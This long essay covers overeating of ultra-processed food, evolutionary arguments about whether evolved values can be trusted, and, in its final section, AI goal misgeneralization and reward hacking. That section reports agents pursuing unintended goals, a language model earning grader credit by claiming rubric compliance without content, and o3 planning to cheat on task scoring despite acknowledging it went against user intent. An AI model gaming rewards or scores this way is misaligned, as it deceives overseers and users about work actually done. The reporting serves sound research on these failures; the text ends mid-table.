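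Even a short delay in feeling full could matter. Suppose fullness always lags ten minutes behind what a person has eaten. In those ten minutes, someone eating 48 kilocalories a minute takes in 170 more than someone eating 31, or 510 more over three meals. That is almost exactly the gap in the 2019 trial, but the match depends on the assumed ten-minute lag, so it shows only that eating speed could be enough to explain the gap.

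The best test is a Dutch trial, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025), which gave 41 adults two diets for two weeks each. Both diets consisted almost entirely of ultra-processed food and had the same energy density, but one had textures that people eat slowly. People ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day on the slower diet, and 37 of the 41 ate at least 80 fewer. They felt about equally hungry and full on both diets and liked them equally, rating each around 70 out of 100.

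The slower diet also contained less fat, but adjusting for that left a gap of 310 kilocalories. People ate more of the meals they liked better, but this effect was equal on both diets, and adjusting for it hardly changed the gap. The liking scores were based on a single bite at the start of each meal, so they did not measure whether the softer food stayed pleasant for longer.

Eating speed cannot be the whole explanation. Hall's follow-up found no significant difference in eating rate, although people ate about 1,000 kilocalories a day more on one diet than on another. But if the slides give the rate by weight, people eating the denser food still took in calories faster.

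A person who eats too fast to notice fullness overeats because the signal that should stop him arrives too late. This is not one of the three errors, because he can be right about what the food is and what it will do, and can care about his health as much as he should.

### Protein, fat and carbohydrate

Another explanation is that people eat until they have had enough protein. If food contains proportionally less of it, they have to eat more in total:

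energy eaten = protein needed ÷ share of energy that comes from protein

Protein supplied 15.6% of the energy in the unprocessed food on offer in the 2019 trial and 14.0% in the ultra-processed food. Someone who eats 2,500 kilocalories on the first diet would need about 2,790 on the second to get the same protein. People ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets, and all the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat. Hall and colleagues calculate that eating more to get the same protein could explain at most about half of the calorie gap. They also point out that people could instead have met their need by choosing the foods richest in protein. In the follow-up, protein supplied between 18% and 20% of the energy in the meals on all four diets, and a large gap still appeared.

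If the explanation is right, the kind of error depends on why people don't choose the protein-rich foods. They make a value error, by the standard of health, if their appetite ranks a shortage of protein as worse than a surplus of energy, though this ranking would have done little harm when surplus energy was rare. They make a forecast error if savoury flavouring leads them to expect protein from a starchy snack.

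Fat and carbohydrate may also be more tempting together than apart. Few natural foods are rich in both. HealthDay's *People on unprocessed diet eat more food but fewer calories* (2026) describes Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2019 trial. They found that people on the unprocessed diet chose foods with a less even balance of carbohydrate and fat, and suggest that this helped to keep calories down. They looked for the pattern after the trial, and it could be a by-product of which foods were on the menu. If the combination's appeal is out of proportion to its benefit, this is a value error, like a bird's preference for a giant egg if the bird simply values size. The 200-kilocalorie difference associated with hyper-palatable food in Hall's follow-up is tentative evidence of such an effect.

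### Sweetness without calories

Diet drinks might teach the body that sweetness doesn't predict calories, so that it no longer prepares for the calories in sugar, or people don't stop eating soon enough after consuming them. This would be a forecast error, but these trials give little reason to think it caused the overeating. People in the 2019 trial ate about 93 grams of sugar a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the unprocessed one, so they were not eating more to get extra sugar. However, none of the trials varied sweetness separately from calories, and two weeks may be too short for the body to unlearn the connection.

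### Wanting without liking

Pleasantness ratings measure liking, so people could have wanted the ultra-processed food more without enjoying it more. This would be a value error, because the motivation to eat would be stronger than either the pleasure or the benefit justified. One popular version of this idea is that such food is addictive because it releases dopamine in the brain as drugs do.

Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, measured the brain's dopamine response to a milkshake high in fat and sugar in 50 adults. They scanned each person's brain after an overnight fast and again from half an hour after the first sip. Before each scan, they injected a tracer that binds to dopamine receptors. When the brain releases dopamine, it displaces some of the tracer, so binding falls. Average binding was 2.9 both times,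 and the response was not significantly related to body fat.

Stimulant drugs lower this measure by 10% to 20%. Nicotine lowers it by only about 5%, which is close to the limit of what the method can detect. The milkshake therefore does not seem to act like a stimulant, but it could release as much dopamine as nicotine without the scan showing it. Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023) did detect a response in a pilot study, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*. Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive results in such small studies may be due to chance.

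Individual responses varied widely. People whose binding fell after the milkshake rated it more pleasant than the others did (73 against 48) and wanted more of it (56 against 26). This comparison doesn't support the idea that such food separates liking from wanting, since both were higher in the same people. But the researchers had grouped people by their scan results, and across the whole group neither rating was significantly related to the dopamine response.

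The UPDATE trial offers better evidence about wanting. Cravings for savoury food fell by about 10 points more on the minimally processed diet than on the ultra-processed one, and people found it easier to resist a food they had named as hard to resist. They also rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower, so a change in liking could have contributed.

*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) reports a trial in which 27 people aged 18 to 25 ate no more at a buffet after two weeks on an ultra-processed diet than after two weeks on a comparison diet. Both diets were served in fixed amounts and had the same energy density. The result does not support the idea that a few weeks of ultra-processed food teaches people to want more food in general. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more after the ultra-processed diet, but this came from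 an exploratory analysis of part of a small group, so it needs repeating.

Energy density and eating speed have the strongest experimental support as causes of overeating. Both can lead people to eat too much even when they get no more pleasure from the food and don't mistake it for another.

### What past scarcity can explain

People probably like energy-rich food partly because energy was hard to get in the evolutionary past. It is a stronger claim that scarcity left people with a drive to eat as much as they can whenever food is plentiful. In the 2019 trial, the researchers offered participants more than 5,400 kilocalories a day on both diets. On the unprocessed diet, participants ate less than half of that and lost weight. They had the same genes and evolutionary past on both diets, so anyone who explains overeating by past scarcity also has to explain which features of food lead to it,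 and why.

Biologists also disagree about how strongly famine shaped human appetite. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel suggested that genes which now promote diabetes had spread because they helped people store energy between famines. John Speakman has objected that if famine had favoured fatness so strongly for so long, nearly everyone should have inherited the tendency, yet many people in rich countries stay lean. A taste for energy-rich food could also have been useful without famine, because growth, pregnancy and long journeys need fuel. We can't measure our ancestors' appetites, so it is easy to fit explanations of this kind to whatever people eat now.

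### Calorie labels

Calorie labels apply the information test on a large scale. If people overeat because they underestimate the calories in food, telling them should help.

Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, calorie labels reduced the calories people chose by 0.06 standard deviations. The standard deviation for a 600-kilocalorie meal is about 185 kilocalories, so the reduction is 11 kilocalories, or 1.8%. Only eight studies measured what people ate. They suggest a larger reduction of 35 kilocalories, or 5.9%, but most took place in laboratories, and the reviewers have little confidence in the result.

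This does not show that few people have their facts wrong. Some diners don't read the label, and others read it without knowing how many calories they need. An average also hides differences between people. If one diner in 20 had badly underestimated a meal and then chose 220 kilocalories less, while the others changed nothing, the average would still fall by 11. And if eating speed or stomach volume determines when a person stops, the label can correct their estimate of the calories without changing how much they eat.

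A large effect would be just as hard to interpret, because a label might work by making a diner feel guilty about a dessert whose calories she had guessed correctly. To find out whether labels correct forecasts, researchers would have to ask people to estimate the calories beforehand and check whether those who guessed too low changed their choices most.

Small reductions can still be useful, because a label reaches everyone who buys the food. One expert commenting on the review for the Science Media Centre (2025) recommended combining labels with measures on price and portion size.

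### Changing the food or its price

Manufacturers can change what people eat without changing anyone's beliefs or tastes. In the Dutch trial, people ate 14% less on the slower diet without any advice, and liked it just as much. In Hall's follow-up, people ate far less ultra-processed food when it was less energy-dense. These effects are much larger than those of labels, but the researchers controlled nearly everything the participants ate, whereas a shopper who finds a loaf too firm can buy a softer one.

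A change of texture would reduce eating in someone who underestimates calories, someone who cares too little about his health or someone who simply eats fast, so the remedy's success does not show that the eater's judgement was sound. The remedy is useful because public-health officials don't need to diagnose each person before using it.

In the 2019 trial, the ingredients for 2,000 kilocalories a day cost an estimated $106 a week for the ultra-processed diet and $151 for the unprocessed one, so the diet that led to weight gain was also cheaper. A tax on cola can lead a cola drinker to buy less even though he knows all about sugar and likes cola as much as before, because he pays the tax now, whereas diabetes is years away. The tax would also deter a buyer who had misjudged the sugar content, so one cannot tell from a fall in sales which error was common.

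Britain's levy on sugary drinks shows how price and supply can work together. The rate depends on how much sugar a drink contains, which gave manufacturers a reason to use less. In 2021 David Pell and colleagues estimated that, a year after the levy began, households were buying about the same volume of soft drinks as they would have without it, but with about 10% less sugar. Many people could therefore cut down on sugar without giving up soft drinks or learning anything about them.

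### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 is a hormone the gut releases after a meal, and it helps people feel full. Drugs such as semaglutide imitate it and last much longer. In STEP 1, a large trial, adults with overweight or obesity lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks on semaglutide, compared with 2.4% on a placebo. Both groups also had advice on diet and exercise.

The drugs reduce hunger and probably wanting. John Blundell and colleagues reported in 2017 that 30 people with obesity, allowed to eat as much as they liked for a day, ate 24% fewer calories after 12 weeks on semaglutide than after 12 weeks on a placebo. They also had less hunger, fewer cravings and a weaker preference for fatty food. In 2025 Corby Martin and colleagues found that tirzepatide, which imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, also reduced hunger and cravings.

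It is less clear whether the drugs change liking. A weaker preference for fatty food could mean that people enjoy it less, or that they enjoy it as much as before but feel less drawn to it. Hunger makes food more pleasant, so a drug could also reduce the pleasure of eating by making people less hungry. A better test would be to give people small tastes of the same foods on and off the drug, when they are equally hungry, and measure how much they enjoy each taste and how hard they will work for more.

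The size of the weight loss does not show that excessive hunger caused the overeating. A person who overeats because his food is soft and energy-dense will also eat less if a drug makes him feel full sooner. The drug could also help someone with a normal appetite who badly underestimates calories, even though it would not improve his estimates.

The effects of stopping the drug are more informative. In a follow-up of some STEP 1 participants, people regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping both the drug and the lifestyle advice. More than a year of eating less had evidently not given most of them an appetite that would keep the weight off. But they still had the same shops and kitchens, so the food around them could also have contributed to the regain.

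## How far evolved value judgements can be trusted

A desire can serve an animal's fitness without being a guide to what is good. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and the mothers soon become ready to mate again. A lion that does this may leave more descendants, so he makes no value error by the standard of fitness. If a man had the same urge towards his stepchildren, acting on it would be terrible, however many descendants it brought him.

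Most human values are less alarming, but they have the same kind of history. Parents love their children partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. Philosophers disagree about whether that history gives us any reason to doubt that children matter.

### Street's dilemma

The best-known argument that evolution creates a problem here comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Her target is *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone feels about them, even after careful thought. *Antirealists* hold that what is good depends in some way on what people value. Her argument has four premises:

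1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value.
2. This influence is either unrelated to the independent truths that realists believe in, or related to them.
3. If it is unrelated, our values could match those truths only by coincidence, so most of our values are probably mistaken.
4. If it is related, our ancestors must have done better because they could grasp those truths, but there is a better explanation of why they valued what they did.

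Street concludes that we should give up realism. She doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because an antirealist can accept this history and keep most of our values.

Street's evidence for the first premise is that people almost everywhere hold the values we would expect natural selection to produce. They think that they should try to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would walk off cliffs and attack their young. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks that selection shaped simpler feelings and urges, which then influenced people's beliefs. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a belief such as "I ought to return favours".

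Street admits that this history is partly speculative. *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* goes further, arguing that we don't yet have the evidence to choose between histories of morality that would undermine moral knowledge and those that would not. This argument weakens the first premise but may not help the realist much, since not knowing which history is true could itself be a reason for doubt.

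To support the third premise, Street compares our values to a boat that sets out for Bermuda and drifts with the wind and tides. It might arrive, but only by luck. A creature could value countless things, so it would take a great deal of luck for selection to have pushed us towards the right ones.

The fourth premise compares two explanations of why parents value their children. A realist might say that children really do matter, and that seeing this helped our ancestors. Street's explanation is that parents who felt this way fed and protected their children, so more of the children survived. Her explanation is simpler because it doesn't mention an independent truth about value. It is also clearer, because we can see why it helps to notice a fire or a predator, but it is hard to see how a moral truth could help or harm anyone who failed to notice it.

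Her explanation also covers values that we reject. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which probably helped our ancestors because group members were more likely to be relatives or to return a favour. Many people now think this tendency is wrong, so a realist can hardly say that it evolved because it was right. The same process seems to have produced both the love of children and the dislike of outsiders, so we can't tell from a value's evolutionary success whether it is right.

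A realist could answer that people might grasp moral truths even if selection never favoured the ability to do so. People can do astrophysics, which their ancestors never needed, because they evolved more general abilities. Street replies that an ability to grasp moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and that such an ability is no more likely than an eye to arise by accident. But astrophysics seems to need only observation and general reasoning, not a specialised ability. The realist's main difficulty is showing that general reasoning can discover values as well as facts.

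### Why a belief about a predator is different

Wilkins and Griffiths argue in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains* that even if evolution casts doubt on moral beliefs, it does not cast doubt on all beliefs. They look for what they call a "Milvian bridge", a link between a belief being true and being useful. The name comes from a battle in 312, which the emperor Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true.

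The truth of an ordinary factual belief helps explain why having it is useful. An animal that believes a predator is near and runs away benefits if the predator is really there, but wastes energy if it isn't.

Tracking the truth can be a way of raising fitness, so Wilkins and Griffiths think the objection that natural selection favours fitness and not truth confuses a means with an end. Some frogs, for example, signal by waving a leg. Biologists can ask whether this spread because it is quiet or because the noise of a stream doesn't drown it out. But it makes no sense to ask whether it spread because it works in noise or because it raises fitness, since working in noise is how it raises fitness. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its oxygen, and it is hard to see what benefit could make up for this other than mostly true beliefs. Animals still make mistakes,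 because accuracy takes energy and a false alarm is often safer than a missed danger.

| Belief | Does its truth help explain why it was useful? | Could its truth depend on people's attitudes? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts, such as a predator nearby | Yes | No |
| Science | Indirectly, because ordinary reasoning supports its methods | No |
| Morality | No | Perhaps |
| Religion | No | Few believers would accept this |

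Evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs refer to the benefits of cooperation and never to the detection of moral facts, so they give us no reason to think that evolution made these beliefs accurate. Darwin suggested that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Wilkins and Griffiths conclude that this is a problem only for people who think there are moral facts independent of us. Religious beliefs are more vulnerable to this problem, because most believers do think that God exists independently of them. A leading explanation of religious belief is that people see hidden agents behind natural events because failing to notice a real agent used to be more dangerous than imagining one. But such an explanation does not show that a belief is false, and someone may have other grounds for it.

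The pleasure of eating ripe fruit is a value judgement, but like the belief about the predator, it helped our ancestors because it was accurate. The fruit really did nourish them. If valence represents what is good for the organism, as Carruthers holds, its accuracy is part of the reason it evolved. So we have an evolutionary reason to trust feelings about what is good *for* us, at least in the conditions where they evolved, but this reason doesn't extend to feelings about what is morally right.

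### Two caves

Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, thinks the contrast between perception and morality is an illusion. He distinguishes how a method of forming beliefs gets things right from how we came to have it. Sight gets things right because a berry's colour causes our belief about its colour. On his view, basic moral principles are true at all times and places, so a creature born believing them will always be right about them, even though the principles have no effect on it.

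To explain how we came to have reliable methods, Dogramaci imagines creatures that survive only if they get into a cave with a boulder across its entrance. In one version, the boulder moves when a creature says "open sesame". In the other, the boulder has a traffic light and moves only when a creature names the colour showing. In both versions, selection would produce creatures that can open the cave. Those at the traffic light have to respond to its colour, while the others can be born saying the right words. Dogramaci compares perception to naming the colours, and the belief that we should care for our children to saying "open sesame".

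Saying something that works is different from saying something true, but Dogramaci connects the two by claiming that a signal means the condition in which it works. If creatures got into a cave by saying "red" when the light was green, "red" would mean green in their language. "Open sesame" would likewise stand for the condition in which it works, which always holds. On this view, creatures in both caves whose signals work also represent their situation correctly.

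He also explains why we expect evolution to favour truth in perception but not in morality. There are too many colours, shapes and sounds to list, so we sum up what a successful animal does by saying that it perceives what is *true*. We don't need that word for morality because the basic moral principles are few enough to list.

He may be right about the word, but "green" and "ought" still differ. If a creature says "green" at a red light, the boulder doesn't move, and that failure shows that the signal was wrong. If people had evolved like lions, those who believed they ought to kill their stepchildren might have left the most descendants. Their belief would then work for them as "open sesame" does, and if what works is also true, their belief would be true. Perhaps their word "ought" would mean something different from ours, but then neither group would be mistaken, and Street would count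 that as antirealism. If they would be mistaken, a belief can work without being true, and Dogramaci's explanation no longer connects the two.

Dogramaci would probably say that the lion-like people are unrealistic. He assumes that any intelligent, social creatures with enough to live on would come to value life and health, and he blames much human cruelty on scarcity. His claim covers only broad points of agreement like the value of life and health, not the disputes between moral theories. But his case depends on the assumption that such creatures would come to share these values, and he does not argue for it.

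He also admits that his explanation is partly circular, because we have to rely on our moral beliefs to judge them reliable. He points out that we rely on perception in the same way when we study how our eyes work. The comparison is fair and shows that circularity alone does not make our moral beliefs less trustworthy than perception.

### What the other replies assume

Street's own solution is that value depends on our attitudes. On one such view, a person has a reason to do something if she would still think so after making all her value judgements fit with one another and with the facts. People can still be wrong on this view. For example, a man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that belief after making his judgements fit in this way. This reply assumes that there is no standard of value beyond our attitudes. If the lion-like people's values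 fitted together well enough, killing stepchildren would be right for them, which many people find harder to believe than realism.

The philosopher David Enoch defends realism by proposing a third fact that links our beliefs to moral truth, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains. Two clocks can agree without either affecting the other if the same person set them both. For Enoch, the linking fact is that survival is good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive, and because survival is good, many of the resulting values are roughly correct. This explains why our values match moral truth without relying on coincidence, but it assumes that survival is good, which is the sort of belief in question. The lion-like people could defend their values in the same way by assuming that it is good to replace other males' offspring with one's own. A realist can answer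 that every explanation has to start somewhere, and that the goodness of survival is a more reasonable starting point. That may be so, but only someone who already trusts some of our values will agree.

Pain is a hard case for Street because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She replies that this depends on what pain is. After certain drugs or operations, some patients say that they feel the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them. If another drug made a patient enjoy the sensation, and it still counted as pain, it's hard to see why it would give him any reason to stop it, although he might want to heal the broken leg that causes it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person dislikes it, then its badness depends partly on that attitude.

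A realist can answer this. Street allows that Hitler was depraved partly because of what he valued, and that a realist can still think his depravity is a fact whatever anyone's opinion of it. A realist can likewise accept that pain involves dislike and hold that experiences people dislike in this way are bad for them, whatever anyone's opinion. This reply assumes only that principle, which few people would reject. But it supports much less than the whole of morality, because it leaves open whether one person's pain gives anyone else a reason to help.

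Another reply is that people can correct their evolved values by thinking about them. Street objects that we can only judge some of our values by relying on others. If selection distorted them all, the values we used to make the corrections would be distorted too. The realist therefore has to find at least one value that evolution didn't distort.

Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, discusses the principle that everyone's well-being counts equally. Selection is unlikely to have favoured this principle, because people who follow it sometimes sacrifice themselves for strangers. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think we discover it by reason, as we do mathematical truths. Guy Kahane objects that we can't apply the principle until we know what well-being is, and that we probably believe pleasure is good because seeking it helped our ancestors. Beliefs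 that don't help us reproduce can also be false. If we trusted all of them and distrusted every evolved belief, we would have to prefer the view that the best life is one of philosophical contemplation without comforts.

Jaquet treats the value of pleasure differently from the duty to count everyone equally. On this view, what is good for a person depends on that person's attitudes. Pleasure is good for us because we like it, and pain would be good for us if we had evolved to want it. The duty does not depend on anyone's attitudes. This defends the value of pleasure against the evolutionary argument, but Jaquet still has to assume that reason can discover the duty. Showing that selection did not favour belief in the duty is not enough, because people might have learned it from a culture that also had no way of detecting moral truth.

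A final reply is that the argument undermines too much. If we must give up any belief that we can't support without relying on other beliefs of the same kind, we must also give up beliefs based on sight, because we can't test our eyes without using our senses. But if we must give up only beliefs that we have good reason to think are mistaken, the history of our values is not enough, because we would need to know the moral truth to show that selection led us away from it. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, challenges debunkers on this point by asking what counts as evidence of error.

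A debunker's best answer lies between these two standards. If you learned that a hypnotist had made you believe your neighbour was a thief, you should doubt the belief even without evidence that the neighbour was honest, because you would have believed it whether or not it was true. Wilkins and Griffiths's comparison explains why we need not doubt sight for the same reason. Critics who reject this answer have to assume that it is reasonable to keep a belief whose truth had nothing to do with our coming to hold it. That assumption is easier to accept for morality as a whole, which we cannot check against anything outside it, than for a single value. We can explain the dislike of outsiders, for example, without supposing that it is right, and our other values count against it. The evolutionary argument is therefore more useful for questioning particular values than for rejecting them all.

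### Values learned from a group

Culture also shapes what feels good. In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, Carruthers asks why our beliefs have little effect on what we see but a large effect on how pleasant or unpleasant things feel. If feelings guide us towards what is good for us, we might expect evolution to have protected them from false beliefs as well.

Many kinds of experiment provide evidence that beliefs change feelings. People who expect to smell body odour find even clean air unpleasant. Hearing one short story about an unfamiliar group changes how people feel about its members, and the change persists through many rounds of training meant to reverse it. Children's attitudes to invented groups changed when someone told the children that one group was good and the other bad, but not when experimenters repeatedly paired the groups with pleasant or unpleasant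 things.

Just belonging to a group has a similar effect. When experimenters divide people into groups at random, for example by giving some of them green T-shirts, the members immediately like and trust one another more and share more with one another. Five-year-olds do this too, and their bias is about as strong as racial bias at that age. In one study, the brain's main reward centre responded when a member of the person's own group received something good, and people with a stronger response gave more to their group.

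People even come to prefer things they only think they chose. In one experiment, volunteers pressed a button after two flashes on a screen, and the experimenters told them they had subconsciously picked one holiday destination over another. The flashes had shown no destinations, but the volunteers afterwards gave a higher rating to the one they had supposedly picked.

Carruthers suggests that beliefs about value turn into feelings because of an adaptation for quickly taking on the values of one's tribe. For most of human history, he says, people lived in tribes of about 1,000 adults, split into bands of about 30. Members of a tribe shared tastes, customs and rules, and anyone who did not fit in risked ridicule or exile. A child who was told that a plant was poisonous did better to feel disgust straight away than to learn by eating it. Carruthers sees no benefit in preferring whatever one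 happens to have picked, or in a dummy pill making an injury hurt less, so he thinks these are side effects of the same general mechanism.

The experiments are much better evidence that beliefs change feelings than that a single mechanism evolved for this purpose. Carruthers calls his argument speculative. He also accepts that belonging to a group might directly make people like it, which would then lead them to expect good things of it, rather than the reverse.

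If he is right, the values we learn from a group can be more reliable than those we inherit. They can suit the present better, because a group can change its mind within a generation. They can also contain knowledge that would be too dangerous for each person to learn alone, such as how to prepare a poisonous root. However, some shared values benefit people only because others share them. A Machiguenga man who ate snake might lose more through his neighbours' disapproval than he gained in protein. His disgust would then be useful to him without being evidence that snake is bad to eat.

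Neither inherited nor learned values are more reliable in general. Inherited values are a good guide to needs that have stayed the same, such as the need for water. Learned values are a better guide to local and recent dangers if the group can see the results of its mistakes. A group will soon notice a food that makes people ill within hours, but it is much less likely to notice one that causes disease decades later, or a custom that harms only outsiders. Warmth between group members can also mislead them. In a tribe, this warmth came with real help in times of need, but people who merely wear the same T-shirt may have no more reason to help one another than strangers do.

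Feelings that come from beliefs can also make people too confident. Suppose a girl thinks a berry is as likely to be harmful as not. Then an elder who is right about plants 70% of the time tells her it is harmful. She should now be 70% sure. The warning also makes her feel disgust at the berry. If she treats her disgust as a second, independent sign that is also right 70% of the time, she will be about 84% sure. But she has no new evidence about the berry, because she would have felt the same disgust if the elder had been wrong. Similarly, if everyone in a village learned their disgust from the same elder, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the elder's warning.

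### When a feeling is good evidence of benefit

Thirst on a hot day is good evidence that a drink of water will help. It evolved because water met a need that people still have, it fades once they have drunk enough, and it doesn't depend on what anyone has told them. But thirst isn't evidence that a particular glass of water is safe. If the water carries cholera, the thirsty person is still right to want water but is mistaken in expecting this glass to help.

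A cola drinker's pleasure is weaker evidence that cola is good for him, because he already gets enough energy without it. If a food makes him sick within an hour, his dislike of it is better evidence of harm, provided he blames the right food.

A feeling learned from other people is only as good as evidence as the experience it came from. Someone who dislikes a mushroom because her neighbours warned her about it should ask whether any of them had seen it make someone ill, or whether they were all repeating the same story. If several of them had separately seen it make someone ill, she has good reason to avoid the mushroom, and her dislike helps her do so when she is hungry.

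## How to check the values of trained AI systems

Like an animal, an AI system can do harm because it has the facts wrong or because it pursues the wrong thing. Its designers may also choose a bad reward to train it with. People usually judge such a system by what its designers or users intended, and those intentions may be good or bad.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by reinforcement learning, and the robot leaves a customer's kitchen dirty. The robot may have misread the situation, for instance by mistaking a stain for part of the floor's pattern. Or the company may have specified the reward badly. If the robot earned a reward whenever its camera detected no dirt, it could have learned to point the camera at the ceiling. Or the reward may have been right, but the robot learned the wrong goal from it. If the dirt in every training room lay beside the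 door, the robot may have learned to scrub beside doors. This last failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

A robot's "goal" here is whatever best predicts what it does across many situations. The word doesn't imply that the robot feels anything.

| Failure | Behaviour in the new situation | Score there by the training reward |
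|---|---|---|
| The system misreads the situation | Often clumsy or aimless | Low |
| The reward was badly specified | Competent | High |
| The system learned a different goal | Competent | Low |

The last column is useful because designers can fill it in without knowing how the system works internally, by scoring the new behaviour with the original reward. But competent behaviour with a low score can come from a single misperception as well as from wrong values. A robot that mistakes a patterned rug for a dirty one may scrub it skilfully, much as a male jewel beetle courts a bottle it mistakes for a female.

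Watching the robot during training cannot rule out a wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training even when, outside training, the best behaviour for one is very poor by the standard of the other.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged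 the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting coins would have hidden much of this, because an agent running through a level often hits the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

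The agent's behaviour fit two goals, running to the right and running to the wall. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was running to the right, not to the wall. But a second part of the agent, which estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. These estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the estimates alone would have been wrong.

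The agent failed because its training gave it no reason to prefer coins to the end of the level, not because coins were too hard to see. It may never have learned to pick them out, since it had no need to. But agents of the same design learned to go for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere.

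In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so the agent needed every key it could collect. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Like the ape that stayed up the fruit tree, it had come to treat a means as an end, collecting keys even when it didn't need them to open chests.

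Telling a misdirected agent from an incompetent one can be harder than it was in CoinRun, so the researchers also proposed a measure. They calculated how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal, averaged over all possible goals, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a rule with no goal. If both kinds of agent are equally likely beforehand, then

probability of a goal = p(path if there is a goal) ÷ [p(path if there is a goal) + p(path if there is none)]

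On a small grid, an agent that went to where its target used to be scored 0.9999, and one that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point scored about 0.07. The method requires a list of possible goals and a probability for each. These are easy to specify when a goal is a square on a grid, but Langosco and colleagues accept that specifying them is generally hard and soon needs too much computation.

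### What earlier training leaves behind

Designers often train a system on one task and then another. Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents this way in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to find a second one. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, usually a pair it had never encountered together, and recorded which it reached first.

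The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training had taught them how to choose. A single score for each object, set separately for each agent, correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs not used to set the scores.

Agents trained on one goal and then another were still attracted to features of the first goal, even when the second did not share them. If the two goals had a feature in common, reversing the order of training could change an agent's preferences considerably. A designer therefore cannot reliably predict what such an agent will pursue from its latest reward alone, and needs to know its whole training history.

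It is harder to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Rewards that credit the wrong thing

Language models are the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning, using a *grader* to score their answers. The grader may be another language model, a program that runs tests, or a person.

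*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a badly specified reward. A grader scored answers to science questions against a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain. One model increasingly earned high scores by claiming to meet the requirements without supplying the content. A search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the researchers regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

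A second model, prepared differently before this stage of training, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. A system therefore learns to exploit a flaw in the reward only if it comes across the flaw. The first model had started from answers written to satisfy the rubric, which may have made it more likely to produce claims of compliance by chance.

People can also make mistakes when grading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless flaw in the reward OpenAI used when trying to give its ChatGPT models a "nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several models began to bring them up constantly.

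Rogero uses the term reward hacking more broadly than the table above does. One of his examples is a model that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them. Its training labels were correct, but it did much worse on scans from unfamiliar sources. By the table's definitions, the model had learned the wrong feature from a sound training signal, so changing the signal would not have helped, though training on more varied scans might have.

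### Models that can describe what the user wanted

Unlike the early agents that exploited faulty rewards, language models can often describe their designers' intentions. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on the scoring of programming and research tasks instead of solving the problem. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, the testers asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

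METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
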